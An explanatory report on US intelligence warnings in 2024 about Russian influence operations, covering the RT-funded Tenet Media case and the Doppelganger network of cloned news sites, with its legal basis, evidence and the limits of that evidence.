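# ODNI's 2024 warnings about Russian content spread by American influencers

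## The Foreign Malign Influence Center and its warning of July 2024

Before the US presidential election of November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, published a series of updates on foreign attempts to sway American voters. The update of 29 July, *100 Days Until Election 2024* (2024), warned that Russia was hiding its role in such attempts behind commercial firms and American voices. Not all of those Americans knew they were serving Russia. On 4 September the Justice Department unsealed two cases detailing such efforts. One concerned Russian state funding of Tenet Media, a video company in Tennessee, and the other concerned a network of fake news sites called Doppelganger.

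ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022, was responsible for the subject. In August 2025 a new director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would move its functions into other offices, and ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the change called the center redundant.

### What the center did

Congress created the center in December 2019, after the intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia tried to influence the 2016 election and undermine public faith in the democratic process. The center did not open until 23 September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). In the statute, codified as *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, Congress gave the center access to everything the government held on foreign malign influence, made it the primary body for analyzing that material, and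 required it to warn Congress and policy-making officials.

An earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC)* (2023), explains that the center's analysts came from across the government and worked on intelligence collected mostly by the National Security Agency, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The center collected no raw intelligence itself. It housed the Election Threats Executive, a post created in 2019 that coordinated the agencies' election work.

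The Foreign Malign Influence Center defined "foreign malign influence" largely by its methods. The center's *FMI Primer* (April 2024) counts foreign influence as malign when it is subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal and aims to divide Americans, weaken confidence in their institutions or sway US policy. "Undeclared" means that a foreign country intends to hide its involvement. A true story could therefore qualify if a state concealed its role in spreading it, and the center stated that it did not evaluate the truth of foreign messaging. The center also had no jurisdiction over domestic groups, ABC News reported in *Presidential election a prime target for foreign disinformation, intelligence officials say*.

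When intelligence pointed to a particular operation, officials followed a set procedure to decide whom to tell. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that analysts at any agency could flag suspicious activity and that career officials decided whether to put it forward. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* describes the later steps. A Credibility Assessment Group, with experts from several agencies, examined the intelligence. A panel of senior officials then considered whether to warn the target privately, through the FBI or Homeland Security, or to recommend a public notice. For a public notice, the director of national intelligence had to convene cabinet secretaries and agency heads. They weighed, among other things, whether disclosure would expose sources and whether it would make the operation less effective. The process took about a week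 on average, or less than a day in an emergency. By June 2024 it had produced one public notification, about threatening emails that Iranian hackers sent to voters in 2020, according to The Cyber Post (2024).

The periodic election updates were more general. ODNI released a short unclassified text on behalf of the intelligence community (IC) as a whole, and officials from ODNI, the FBI and Homeland Security briefed reporters anonymously. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (October 2024) covers the updates and the notification procedure under separate headings. The July text accordingly describes tactics and intentions without exposing any single operation.

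### The terms

The IC distinguishes election influence from election interference. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) defines influence as overt and covert efforts by foreign governments or their agents to affect an election, including its candidates, parties and voters' preferences. Russian online accounts that disparaged mail-in voting in 2020 were an example. Interference targets the technical process of registering voters, casting and counting ballots, or reporting results. A foreign hacker who altered a county's vote totals would be interfering, and the IC found no foreign attempt of that sort in 2020 or 2022. The council treated interference as a subset of influence in 2021, whereas the center's October 2024 primer treats the two as separate. Under either classification, ODNI alleged only influence by Russia in July 2024. An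 official told reporters the same day that the agencies had seen no interference, although somebody was scanning networks related to election infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Americans who spread a foreign state's material are witting if they know the state is behind it and unwitting if they don't. Someone who writes for a website with open ties to the Russian government is presumably witting. Defense One's *US companies are unwittingly pushing foreign disinformation, IC warns* (2024) gives the example of freelancers who were unwitting because they did not know that the Russian Internet Research Agency ran Peace Data, the sham news outlet they wrote for. The terms describe only knowledge of the sponsor, and an unwitting writer may sincerely hold every opinion in the article.

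In foreign influence operations, laundering means passing a state's message through a person or outlet that hides where it came from. The National Intelligence Council describes how Andriy Derkach, a Ukrainian legislator with ties to Russian intelligence, and his associates gave material to Americans linked to the Trump administration and helped produce a documentary that a US television network aired in January 2020. The documentary therefore reached viewers as an American program.

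An influence-for-hire firm runs influence campaigns for a government or another client. According to Defense One, an ODNI official at the July briefing called the product "election influence-in-a-box services".

### The update of 29 July 2024

ODNI began its July discussion of tactics by saying that foreign states were turning to commercial firms, such as marketing and public relations companies. It said these firms have communication and technical skills and move faster than government offices, with fewer bureaucratic hurdles. They also make it harder to establish who is behind a campaign, since an investigator who traces a fake account to a marketing company still has to show who the client was. Avril Haines had already told the Senate's intelligence committee in May that the growth of such firms was one of the trends that made the original instigator harder to find (*DNI Haines Opening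 Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, 2024).

The text is more specific about Russia. ODNI said Moscow was using "Russia-based influence-for-hire firms" to shape American opinion, including in operations related to the election. The firms had built "influence platforms", had "directly and discreetly engaged Americans", and had used improved tools to tailor content for a US audience. The second of these claims is the most important, but it is vague. "Engaged" could mean hired, corresponded with or simply replied to online, and ODNI did not indicate which it meant or whether anyone was paid. It said more briefly that Chinese government agencies had worked with a Chinese technology company to produce content more efficiently.

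ODNI said foreign states still relied on "witting and unwitting Americans" to start useful narratives, spread them and make them believable. It said Russian actors in particular had been building networks of "U.S. and other Western personalities" in the 2024 cycle, who posted on social media and wrote for websites with overt or covert ties to the Russian government. ODNI attributed these networks to "Russian influence actors" and did not link them to the hired firms, so the organizers may have included others. Five weeks later, the Tenet Media indictment accused employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

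ODNI's update referred to both witting and unwitting Americans, but ABC News' *Russia is relying on unwitting Americans to spread election disinformation* (2024) left out "witting" in its headline and first sentence. The update gave no proportions, so it does not show which group was larger. The distinction affects how agencies respond. An FBI official said at the briefing that the agencies discuss whether to warn people who are unwitting, while investigators also look for possible crimes and for work on behalf of a foreign adversary.

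Defense One also misidentified the firms. Its headline said "US companies" were unwittingly pushing disinformation, and its article opened by saying that foreign actors were hiring American marketing firms. The update mentions no American company. It says the firms Russia hired are in Russia, as ABC News also reported from the briefing. Further down, Defense One's own article cites an ODNI official who explained that Russian actors tend to use Russia-based firms, while foreign actors have also bought services in Latin America, the Middle East and elsewhere. Derkach's circle did hire an American firm to petition US officials before the 2020 election, and Tenet Media turned out to be a company in Tennessee. But ODNI alleged nothing of the kind in July, so the headline should not be read as an early description of the Tenet Media case.

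### What officials added at the briefing

Officials told reporters why a foreign state would want to use local voices, which the written update does not explain. In CBS News' *Iran trying to undercut Trump campaign and Russia doing opposite*, an ODNI official said foreign countries calculate that "Americans are more likely to believe other Americans" than content with clear signs of foreign propaganda. ABC News reported that, by the same reasoning, people are also more likely to repost content they think is domestic, so the message spreads without further effort by the sponsor. The written update adds that foreign actors want to use these Americans' own "channels and engagements". A commentator with a following already has the audience that a new fake account would have to build.

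The reasoning is plausible, but it describes only what foreign governments expect. Officials offered reporters no evidence that Russian messages persuaded more people when Americans delivered them. An ODNI official repeated the explanation on 6 September, after the Tenet Media indictment, again describing what foreign countries "typically calculate", according to Scripps News' *Russia, Iran, China are ramping up efforts to influence US election* (2024).

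The July update and the briefing also differed on artificial intelligence. The update mentions only "improved tools", but on the call an official from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, told reporters that foreign operations were using generative AI. The tactics discussed included cloning public figures' voices. Haines had been more explicit in May, telling senators that AI let foreign actors produce authentic-looking messages faster, at greater scale and in more languages. None of these statements tied a particular AI tool to the Russian firms in the update.

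Officials said they had issued twice as many warnings to candidates, election offices and other targets as in the 2022 cycle, though they would not give the number. They attributed the rise partly to greater foreign interest in a presidential race and partly to their own improved detection, so the doubling is a poor measure of growth in foreign activity. The text describes Russia as backing an unnamed presidential candidate. ODNI had said on 9 July that Russia's preference had not changed from past elections, in which the agencies judged that it favored Donald Trump. Officials told reporters that this assessment still held.

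CBS News reported that officials would not specify where any of the firms were operating or whether law enforcement had opened investigations. This is hard to reconcile with Defense One's report of the same call, which gave regions. Officials may have been willing to name parts of the world but nothing more specific.

### What the update left out

ODNI named no firm, website or American in the July text. It gave no sums of money, described no intercepted message or document and, unlike the National Intelligence Council in 2021, attached no level of confidence to its claims about Russia. ABC News pointed to two Russian companies that the US government had sanctioned in March for creating fake websites and social media profiles, but readers of the update alone had nothing they could check. Secrecy explains much of this. The council writes that the IC can rarely reveal the specific information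 behind its conclusions without endangering sources and methods. ODNI was therefore asking the public to be suspicious of American voices in general without helping anyone tell which ones to suspect.

The update also does not estimate the effect of foreign influence, because the IC does not assess whether it changes the outcome of US elections. The National Intelligence Council explained in its 2021 assessment that the agencies' job is to monitor the intentions, capabilities and actions of foreign actors, and that they do not analyze American political processes or public opinion. They would have to do so to estimate how many votes a campaign moved.

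No companion report assesses the effect of foreign influence on voters either. A 2018 executive order requires ODNI to assess foreign interference efforts after each federal election, and requires the Justice Department and Homeland Security to report on the effects of any interference. The *Joint Statement from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security* (2023) says that ODNI's assessment of the 2022 midterms did not cover the impact on the outcome. The departments' own report dealt with damage to election and campaign infrastructure and did not address efforts to sway voters. Even with a wider mandate, the agencies would struggle to isolate the effect of a Russian-backed video, because voters who saw it also saw a great deal else. The Cyber Post reported that an ODNI official told reporters in June 2024 that it was "impossible to measure" whether a foreign influence campaign had ultimately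 succeeded.

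## How RT employees paid for and steered Tenet Media

The Russian state broadcaster RT, formerly Russia Today, lost most of its Western distribution within weeks of Russia's attack on Ukraine in February 2022. Canada, Britain and the European Union banned its broadcasts, and RT closed its American operation after the big US television distributors dropped it. In February 2024, its editor-in-chief said on Russian television that RT had since built "an entire empire of covert projects" to influence public opinion in the West. That September, US prosecutors quoted the statement in their indictment, *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), and described Tenet Media as one of the projects.

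A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's evidence, and no court has tested the allegations in this one. Prosecutors did not name the American company or its founders, but reporters soon did. Courthouse News found that "U.S. Company-1" had the same slogan as Tenet, and statements from Tenet's commentators confirmed the match the same day. The founders are Lauren Chen, a Canadian conservative YouTuber, and her husband, Liam Donovan.

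### The founders and the invented investor

Chen had already worked for RT. From March 2021 to February 2022, her Canadian company had a written contract with RT's parent organization and billed it for about 217 videos. About 209 of them appeared on her own YouTube channels, with no mention of RT. She also wrote about 25 opinion articles for RT's website without disclosing in any of them that RT was paying her. Donovan did paid work for RT and its German subsidiary until May 2022. The couple knew that the association with RT put people off. A producer told Donovan that many people agreed to interviews until they heard the name RT.

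In December 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Chen began working with a supposed investor named "Eduard Grigoriann", who wanted to launch a YouTube channel. Grigoriann did not exist, and prosecutors say that one person, whom they do not identify, wrote as him and three of his representatives. The representatives offered Chen $8,000 a month to scout for commentators and soon sent her a shortlist. *Inside the Russian Political Influence Campaign in Canada* (St. Denis, 2024) links the two main targets to Dave Rubin and Tim Pool, who had about 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers.

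Rubin wanted close to $5 million a year, and Pool wanted $100,000 an episode. Chen warned that advertising and sponsorship would hardly cover such fees. Six days later the investor's side told her to go ahead, although a normal investor would probably have refused.

Rubin asked for proof that Grigoriann was real. Chen passed on a one-page profile describing a career at a multinational bank, whose US affiliate has no record of him. Rubin had a problem with the profile's reference to "social justice", which Chen attributed to the phrase's liberal associations. She suggested that the two men talk. Grigoriann, supposedly based in Paris, joined the call an hour early because he was using Moscow time, then searched Google for "time in Paris". One of his representatives had misspelled his surname in at least four emails. Prosecutors describe no use of AI in the scheme, and these mistakes suggest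 that somebody was managing several email accounts by hand.

Both men eventually signed. Rubin's company was to receive $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus and a performance bonus. Pool's was to receive $100,000 for each weekly video, so both deals came to roughly $100,000 a week before Rubin's bonuses. Tenet would own the videos Rubin made under his contract but only license Pool's. Prosecutors quote no clause in either contract dictating what the men would say.

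### Thirty wires

Tenet's bank account received about 30 wire transfers from abroad between October 2023 and August 2024, the last around or just after ODNI's July warning. They totaled about $9.7 million, nearly 90% of the account's deposits over that period. Tenet passed about $8.7 million to the production companies of Rubin, Pool and a third commentator. Chen and Donovan separately invoiced more than $760,000 for their own fees and commissions.

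The founders contracted with and invoiced a British company that had no website, but the money came from seven other entities: three at a single address in Istanbul, three in the United Arab Emirates and one in Mauritius. Many of the wires were labeled as purchases of electronics, including a $318,800 payment in March 2024 that was supposedly for iPhones.

The U.S. Department of Justice links RT to these wires through a private channel on Discord, a group-chat service, where Donovan submitted invoices and one of Grigoriann's representatives confirmed payment. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov, a deputy head of digital media projects at RT, had created the channel and followed its discussions. This is good evidence that RT knew about the payments and was involved in them, but it is indirect evidence of where the money came from, because the department does not trace the wires back to an RT account.

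Tenet's videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube, so the $9.7 million comes to about 61 cents a view. The nearly 2,000 videos averaged around 8,000 views each, which is very low for a company built around commentators with millions of subscribers. These averages exclude views on TikTok, Instagram, X, Facebook and Rumble, and views of anything the commentators reposted from their own accounts. View counts also don't measure how long anybody watched or whether a video changed their mind.

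Figures from Reset Tech, a nonprofit that studies digital threats to democracy, give a far lower price. Its chief executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that over a year the operation drew 20 billion impressions on Twitter and 1.1 billion video views on YouTube, TikTok and Rumble. At $10 million, that is less than a cent per video view. However, these totals appear to cover all the accounts of the people Tenet was paying, including audiences they had built long before. An impression also means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. A view of Tenet's material therefore cost less than sixty-one cents but more than Reset Tech's figures suggest.

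### Bought audiences and dictated posts

RT paid for access to the commentators' existing audiences but got less of it than it wanted. Elena Afanasyeva, an RT producer who worked inside Tenet under the name "Helena Shudra", complained to Chen in February 2024 that several commentators were barely sharing Tenet's posts. Chen replied that their contracts did not require them to. Afanasyeva then joined the company's chat server as "Victoria Pesti", posing as a member of the investor's team, and asked everyone to share posts daily.

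RT had much more control over what Tenet's staff posted. Chen had introduced Kalashnikov to the company as an outside editor hired by the investor, and Kalashnikov then added Afanasyeva to his team. Between January and June 2024, Afanasyeva supplied links to about 841 video clips, which staff "routinely posted" on Tenet's social media accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, though prosecutors do not say how many were posted. In June, Chen let the two Russians post directly.

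One clip showed a well-known American commentator admiring a Russian grocery store. CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026), a magazine profile of Chen, identifies him as Tucker Carlson. A Tenet producer told Donovan that posting the clip "just feels like overt shilling". Donovan replied that Chen wanted it posted, and the producer gave in.

The clearest attempt to dictate an opinion came after the attack on a Moscow concert hall on 22 March 2024, which killed about 145 people. The next day, although news outlets had reported that the Islamic State claimed responsibility, Afanasyeva asked Chen to have one of the commentators discuss the attack and suggested focusing on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle". Chen told her that a commentator was "happy to cover it". Prosecutors do not describe the resulting video, but CJR reports that Benny Johnson, another Tenet commentator, repeated the claim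 that Ukraine was responsible in one of his own videos. The indictment gives no other example of an RT employee asking for a commentator to take a particular line, and it does not allege that RT told Tenet to support a presidential candidate.

DisinfoWatch, a Canadian group that monitors disinformation, concluded that RT employees "freely directed" content, narratives and tone both on Tenet's platform and among its commentators. The evidence supports this for the clips that staff posted but is thin for the commentators. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that the views in the videos "are not uniform" and that the content was "often consistent" with Russia's interest in dividing Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, makes the stronger and less careful claim that most of the views were directed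 toward Russia's publicly stated goals.

### Who knew about RT

Prosecutors allege that Chen and Donovan knew whom they were working for. In 2021, when the couple openly worked for RT, they called it "the Russians" in private messages. In May 2023 Chen wrote that she would ask "the russians" about hiring a producer for the new company. One evening that September, Donovan asked the investor's side why it had not paid an invoice he had submitted two weeks earlier. While they waited for an answer, Chen searched Google for the time in Moscow.

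Some evidence favors Chen. In April 2023 she told Donovan that the "french" had clarified who would own the channel, which fits the cover story. Grigoriann's side had also told her that a "Russian firm" would run the social media accounts, so "the Russians" could have meant a contractor. But two days after the message about the producer, Chen said she had sent the same request to "the investors". Together, those two messages strongly suggest that she thought the investors were Russian, though they do not prove that she knew they were RT.

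In a fundraising appeal that CJR quotes, Chen denied that she and Donovan were Russian propagandists and said Tenet's content came only from "our creators' sincerely held beliefs". Her claim about the content may be true, but it doesn't explain who she thought was funding Tenet.

Prosecutors and all six commentators say the commentators did not know about the Russian money. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges specifically that the founders and the two RT employees deceived Rubin and Pool. "I knew absolutely nothing about any of this fraudulent activity," Rubin wrote. Pool called Vladimir Putin a "scumbag". Johnson referred questions to his lawyers. Nothing in the indictment contradicts the commentators, although Rubin and Pool had both asked who was behind the company and settled for very little information.

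What Tenet's producers knew is less clear. Two of the three had helped make Chen's earlier videos for RT, so they knew about her history with the broadcaster. At Tenet, however, Chen told one of them that "Eduard" had hired Kalashnikov's team. The objections that prosecutors quote are about how particular posts looked, such as the grocery video, and nobody is on record asking who "Helena" was.

### Why concealment was the crime

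The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers anyone who does political, publicity or certain other work in the United States as an agent of a foreign government, company or person. They must register with the attorney general, disclose who pays them and how much, and label the material they distribute. The filings are public, and willfully failing to register is a crime.

FARA does not forbid any opinion. It would have allowed Tenet to publish the same videos with a label naming RT, and viewers could then have judged them for themselves. The government alleges that RT and the founders denied viewers that chance by concealing RT's role.

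Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva are charged with conspiracy to violate FARA, by causing Tenet and its founders to act as unregistered agents, and with conspiracy to commit money laundering. The first charge carries up to five years in prison and the second up to 20. The money laundering provision in the indictment covers sending money into the United States to promote a crime, so prosecutors don't have to show that RT's money came from a crime, only that the defendants conspired to send it in support of the FARA violation. The wires passed through a bank in Manhattan, which helps explain why New York prosecutors brought a case about a company in Tennessee.

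### Paying people for views they already held

The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (2024) is the most detailed study of how the money affected what the influencers said. Its researchers transcribed 4,290 episodes of shows hosted by Pool, Rubin and Johnson since January 2020 and compared them with other American right-wing podcasts and with centrist and center-left ones. They used language models to find passages endorsing pro-Russian narratives. Before the invasion of Ukraine, the three men already spent about four times as large a share of their airtime on Russia as the other right-wing hosts did. Their pro-Russian content rose sharply after the invasion, but the researchers found no evidence that Tenet caused the increase.

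Tenet's videos seldom mentioned Russia, but when they did, certain pro-Russian narratives were more common than on the three men's own shows. One of these was that Western governments do not act in their citizens' interests. Many people with no sympathy for Moscow believe this, so the study probably overstates how pro-Russian some of this material was.

The commentator David Freiheit told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that the researchers' work was "absurd" because Pool and others were making such content before Tenet existed. The researchers agree about the timing, but argue that Russia picked people who were already saying things useful to Russia and gave them more money to say them. Aengus Bridgman, who co-wrote the study, told St. Denis that commentators with more resources "hire more staff and they produce more content".

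Lauren Southern, the only Canadian among the six commentators, told the parliamentary committee in November 2024 that few people had watched Tenet's videos and that undue Russian influence on Canadian issues "didn't happen". But she also testified that Tenet had made it easier to produce better videos more often. She spent $175,000 of the $275,000 she received on researchers, a videographer, an assistant, studio space and travel.

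Bridgman's argument is less convincing for Pool. In *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* (St. Denis, 2026), Jared Holt, a podcaster who follows right-wing media, recalled Pool once telling him that he earned millions of dollars a year. Pool may have produced nearly as much without Tenet's fees. For the best-paid commentators, the evidence that RT bought their association with Tenet is stronger than the evidence that it changed or increased what they said elsewhere.

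### The case since September 2024

About 30 FBI agents searched Chen and Donovan's home in Nashville on the morning of 4 September 2024, CJR reports. They took the couple's devices and froze their bank accounts. YouTube removed Tenet's channel and several of Chen's the next day, and Tenet shut down. Washington had announced sanctions alongside the indictment, and in Moscow the politician Leonid Slutsky dismissed them as a "witch hunt".

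Chen and Donovan lost their right to work in the United States and left the country. The Canadian committee called Chen before it in November, but she refused to answer questions, and its members referred her to the House of Commons for breach of privilege. Marcus Kolga, director of DisinfoWatch, has argued that the founders may have broken Canadian sanctions by taking RT's money. St. Denis asked the Canadian police in 2026 whether they were investigating, but they did not reply.

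The US government has not charged either founder. Several former federal prosecutors told CJR they found this strange. A few speculated that the evidence was too weak, and another speculated that Chen had given the government information in exchange for immunity.

Chen announced on Christmas Day 2025 that she was back in Nashville and thanked border officials and the FBI's new leadership for their help. Joe Rittenhouse, a State Department adviser who had worked on her return, described it as correcting "the wrongs of the past administration". She started a new online show in April 2026. Pool, who in 2024 had presented himself as a victim of the Russian scheme, now contradicted that account by saying that Democrats had invented the case to smear Trump's supporters.

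Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva are probably still in Russia, out of reach of an American court. In May 2026 a Justice Department spokesperson told St. Denis that the department could not discuss any investigations. The department had never published an update on the prosecution. In June, CJR described the case as open "but in paralysis". There is no known court filing after the indictment (24 Cr. 519).

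## Doppelganger and the intelligence updates of September 2024

The other case that the Justice Department unsealed on 4 September 2024 concerned Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that had spread propaganda since at least 2022 through invented news brands and copies of real news sites. An FBI agent described the campaign in the department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), a 277-page filing that quotes internal records of the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company. The department used the affidavit to seize 32 web domains. The affidavit charges nobody, and the agent had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

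### Who ran the campaign

SDA, led by Ilya Gambashidze, and Structura, a neighboring technology company led by Nikolai Tupikin, handled the copied sites. ANO Dialog, under Vladimir Tabak, handled the invented brands. French investigators quoted in the affidavit say ANO Dialog was created in 2019 under the supervision of Russia's presidential administration and Moscow's city government, so it was closer to a state body than a hired firm. The same articles appeared on both kinds of site, which the agent took as a sign of close coordination.

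The evidence of Kremlin direction comes mainly from Gambashidze's notes on at least 20 meetings at the presidential administration between April 2022 and April 2023. Eight of the notes mention "SVK", whom the agent identifies as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, President Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff. SVK commented on proposed themes, and Gambashidze wrote down which ones SVK liked. In July 2022 SVK rejected a plan to target five countries, and the group decided to concentrate on Germany.

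The identification depends on initials and context, but both fit Kiriyenko well, and Gambashidze had no obvious reason to invent a supervisor in his private notes. The evidence about Putin is much weaker. In the press release the Justice Department (2024) issued with the affidavit, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the companies acted "at Putin's direction". The affidavit supports this mainly with a line from January 2023 recording that the participants had "reported to the President about the project".

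### How readers reached the sites

One of the copies, washingtonpost[.]pm, looked nearly identical to The Washington Post's site. (Investigators put the dot in brackets so that nobody can click the address.) Its articles carried a real reporter's name and photograph, and its menu linked to the real newspaper's site. But search engines generally did not index the copies, and anyone who typed in only the domain name got a blank page or an error. Only the full link to a particular article worked.

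The campaign therefore depended on getting people to see its links. Fake profiles posing as Americans posted them in social media comments, and SDA drafted sample comments for characters "living in a small town". The operators also bought Facebook advertisements. Translation invoices connect SDA to the finished articles, because file names on one invoice from December 2023 match headlines on the fake Washington Post and Fox News sites.

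The invented brands aimed at narrower audiences. 50 States of Lie covered American political scandals, and Election Watch covered candidates and polls. *Doppelganger*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), also describes Cropmarket Chronicles, which posed as a farming site for Texans and copied an article from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. MyPride, a brand aimed at LGBTQ Americans, posted memes on Instagram, some of which got more than 500,000 views. That is a large audience for the Doppelganger operation, though DFRLab does not report how many of those viewers read MyPride's articles.

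### The legal ground for the seizures

Against Doppelganger, the government relied on sanctions rather than FARA, the law on foreign agents that prosecutors used in the Tenet Media case. People in the United States need a license to supply goods or services to anyone under sanctions. The United States had sanctioned Kiriyenko in 2021 and Gambashidze, Tupikin, SDA and Structura in March 2024. Leasing them a web domain counts as a service, even if the American company doesn't know who the customer is.

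The money laundering provision from the Tenet Media case also applies to payments that promote sanctions violations. The government may seize property involved in such transactions, so it could seize the domains. In July 2024 one operator paid only $42.90 to renew rrn[.]media, the address of a brand called Reliable Recent News, and $7.66 for another domain. Operators gave false names, often paid in bitcoin, and connected through several layers of rented servers.

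The government also cited trademark law as a reason for seizing four of the domains, which copied The Washington Post, Fox News and the Forward, a Jewish American publication. For the other 28, which included copies of European newspapers and all 19 sites with invented names, its only argument was based on sanctions and money laundering. Neither argument required the government to prove that any article was false.

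### Influencers watched, invented and borrowed

SDA kept a list of more than 2,800 people in 81 countries whom it considered influencers, including politicians, broadcasters, professors and comedians. About 21%, or nearly 600, were based in the United States. Some people took this for a list of recruits, and a few claimed online that Russia was paying all 2,800.

The emptywheel blog post *Doppelgänger Debunking* (2024) explains why that is wrong. SDA kept a second list of more than 1,900 "anti-influencers", whose posts it considered contrary to Russia's aims, and 26% of those accounts were American. SDA is very unlikely to have paid them. According to the Justice Department, SDA put the data it collected into dashboards, which it used to track public opinion and try to measure whether its campaigns were working.

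Being on the list is therefore not evidence of recruitment, but SDA and its supervisors did want to recruit people. Gambashidze wrote in his notes, "we need influencers! A lot of them and everywhere". SDA's plan for the 2024 US election, called "The Good Old U.S.A. Project", proposed working with Americans willing to promote its narratives. Yet the agent names no American influencer whom SDA approached, hired or paid. The Justice Department listed "the deployment of 'influencers' worldwide" among the methods Doppelganger used, which is more than the published evidence supports.

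Another SDA proposal, the "U.S. Social Media Influencers Network", called for fictitious local activists instead of real influencers. SDA wanted 200 Twitter accounts, with two active and two dormant accounts for each state. Staff would run the active ones as activists who supported a political party, using servers in the United States to hide the Russian connection. SDA aimed to reach a million followers within a year, an average of 5,000 per account. The agent does not say whether SDA ever created the accounts.

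SDA also considered using real influencers without their pay or knowledge. A paper attached to the affidavit as Exhibit 3 concedes that mass-posting links to SDA's own sites was "ineffective", because platforms treated links to little-cited sites as spam and deleted the comments. It proposed that bots instead post links to viral statements by well-known influencers, along with news articles, memes and short comments. The paper set a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany combined, so it is evidence of SDA's thinking but not of an operation against Americans. Under a separate plan for Ukraine, SDA would go further and reprint influencers' work on its own site, with a personal section for each, so that readers would think the influencers had written for it.

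| Route | Who speaks | Payment to the speaker | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet Media | Real commentators | Yes, through a front | Bank records, contracts and messages |
| SDA's influencer list | Real people, for themselves | None alleged | The list shows monitoring only |
| "Influencers Network" | Invented Americans | Not applicable | A proposal |
| Sharing real influencers' posts | Real people, through bots | None proposed | A proposal for France and Germany |

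Of these routes, only Tenet Media is known to have paid American commentators with Russian money. But Exhibit 3 describes a problem that Tenet solved for RT by using commentators who already had followers and whose posts platforms had no reason to treat as spam.

### The update of 6 September 2024

ODNI had named no firm in July. Its *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), published two days after the cases became public, named RT, SDA and ANO Dialog as entities that Russia was using to covertly stoke divisions and promote its preferred election outcomes. The update also said that RT had built and used the networks of "U.S. and other Western personalities" that ODNI had attributed in July only to "Russian influence actors". According to the update, RT tried to disguise the content as Americans' own free speech.

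ODNI also said these organizations, among others, were supporting Moscow's efforts to move voters toward "the former President" and away from the vice president. This goes beyond the Tenet Media indictment, in which prosecutors did not allege that RT told the company to back any candidate. ODNI wrote that the week's actions "further demonstrate" its judgment, which implies it had other evidence, but it published none.

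The Treasury Department sanctioned ten people and two entities on 4 September, and the State Department announced its own measures. At ODNI's briefing two days later, officials said election specialists from several agencies were now meeting twice a week to review intelligence and decide whether anyone needed a warning, according to CyberScoop's *Intel officials expect more foreign influence efforts leading up to Election Day* (2024).

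### What the agencies found about AI

Records from Meta and OpenAI gave the FBI evidence that Doppelganger used AI. Meta's records showed pages with names such as "CNN California" and "California BBC", and advertisements attacking US politicians with images and videos that appeared to be AI-generated. OpenAI's records showed that people linked to the campaign had bought accounts for tools such as ChatGPT to write and edit articles and comments. Those accounts used five email addresses, one of which shared devices with 37 other addresses, most of them named after Doppelganger's brands. The Justice Department does not estimate how much of the campaign's output AI produced.

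FBI Director Christopher Wray nevertheless said on 4 September that the case exposed Russia's "reliance on cutting-edge AI to sow disinformation". On 23 September, the intelligence community gave a more restrained assessment in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). It said AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. Russia had made more AI content about the election than Iran or China, including text, images, audio and video. ODNI added that Russia had released and spread this material to varying degrees, so the ranking reflects how much each country produced, not how much voters saw.

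The evidence in the affidavit fits ODNI's description better than Wray's. At the September briefing, an ODNI official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024). The affidavit shows people using commercial software for work that writers and designers could also do, in a campaign that still needed translators, fake profiles and paid advertisements. One of the best-known Russian fakes of the election campaign, a staged video in which a woman accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, did not use AI.

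ODNI said the risk from foreign AI content depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

- get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being detected
- develop sophisticated models of their own
- target and distribute the content strategically

An official told reporters that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas", according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses* (2024). Officials explained little beyond saying that the material was less believable than people might expect and that detection tools often caught it.

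Doppelganger illustrates two of the conditions. Its operators got ChatGPT accounts, but in doing so they left records that the FBI could obtain. SDA also complained about spam filters, a distribution problem that better writing software would not fix. ODNI did not make clear whether a foreign state had to meet all three conditions. A state with a good model of its own would not need to get around a company's restrictions, but it would still have to find an audience.

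ODNI listed "laundering material through prominent figures" among the ways a foreign state might introduce AI content, alongside fake accounts or news sites and supposed leaks. It gave no example and did not specify whether the figures would know the material's source. Using prominent figures would directly address the distribution problem. Tenet Media is the closest case in the September filings, though it involved no known use of AI.

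### Doppelganger after the seizures

The 32 seized domains were only part of the network. The FBI agent had confirmed that Election Watch and another invented brand, Spicy Conspiracy, were online at addresses the warrant did not cover. The operators also had practice in replacing lost sites. In July 2023, a week after French investigators exposed Reliable Recent News, an operator leased a new address for it. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) documented that copies were back under new domain endings a month after the seizures.

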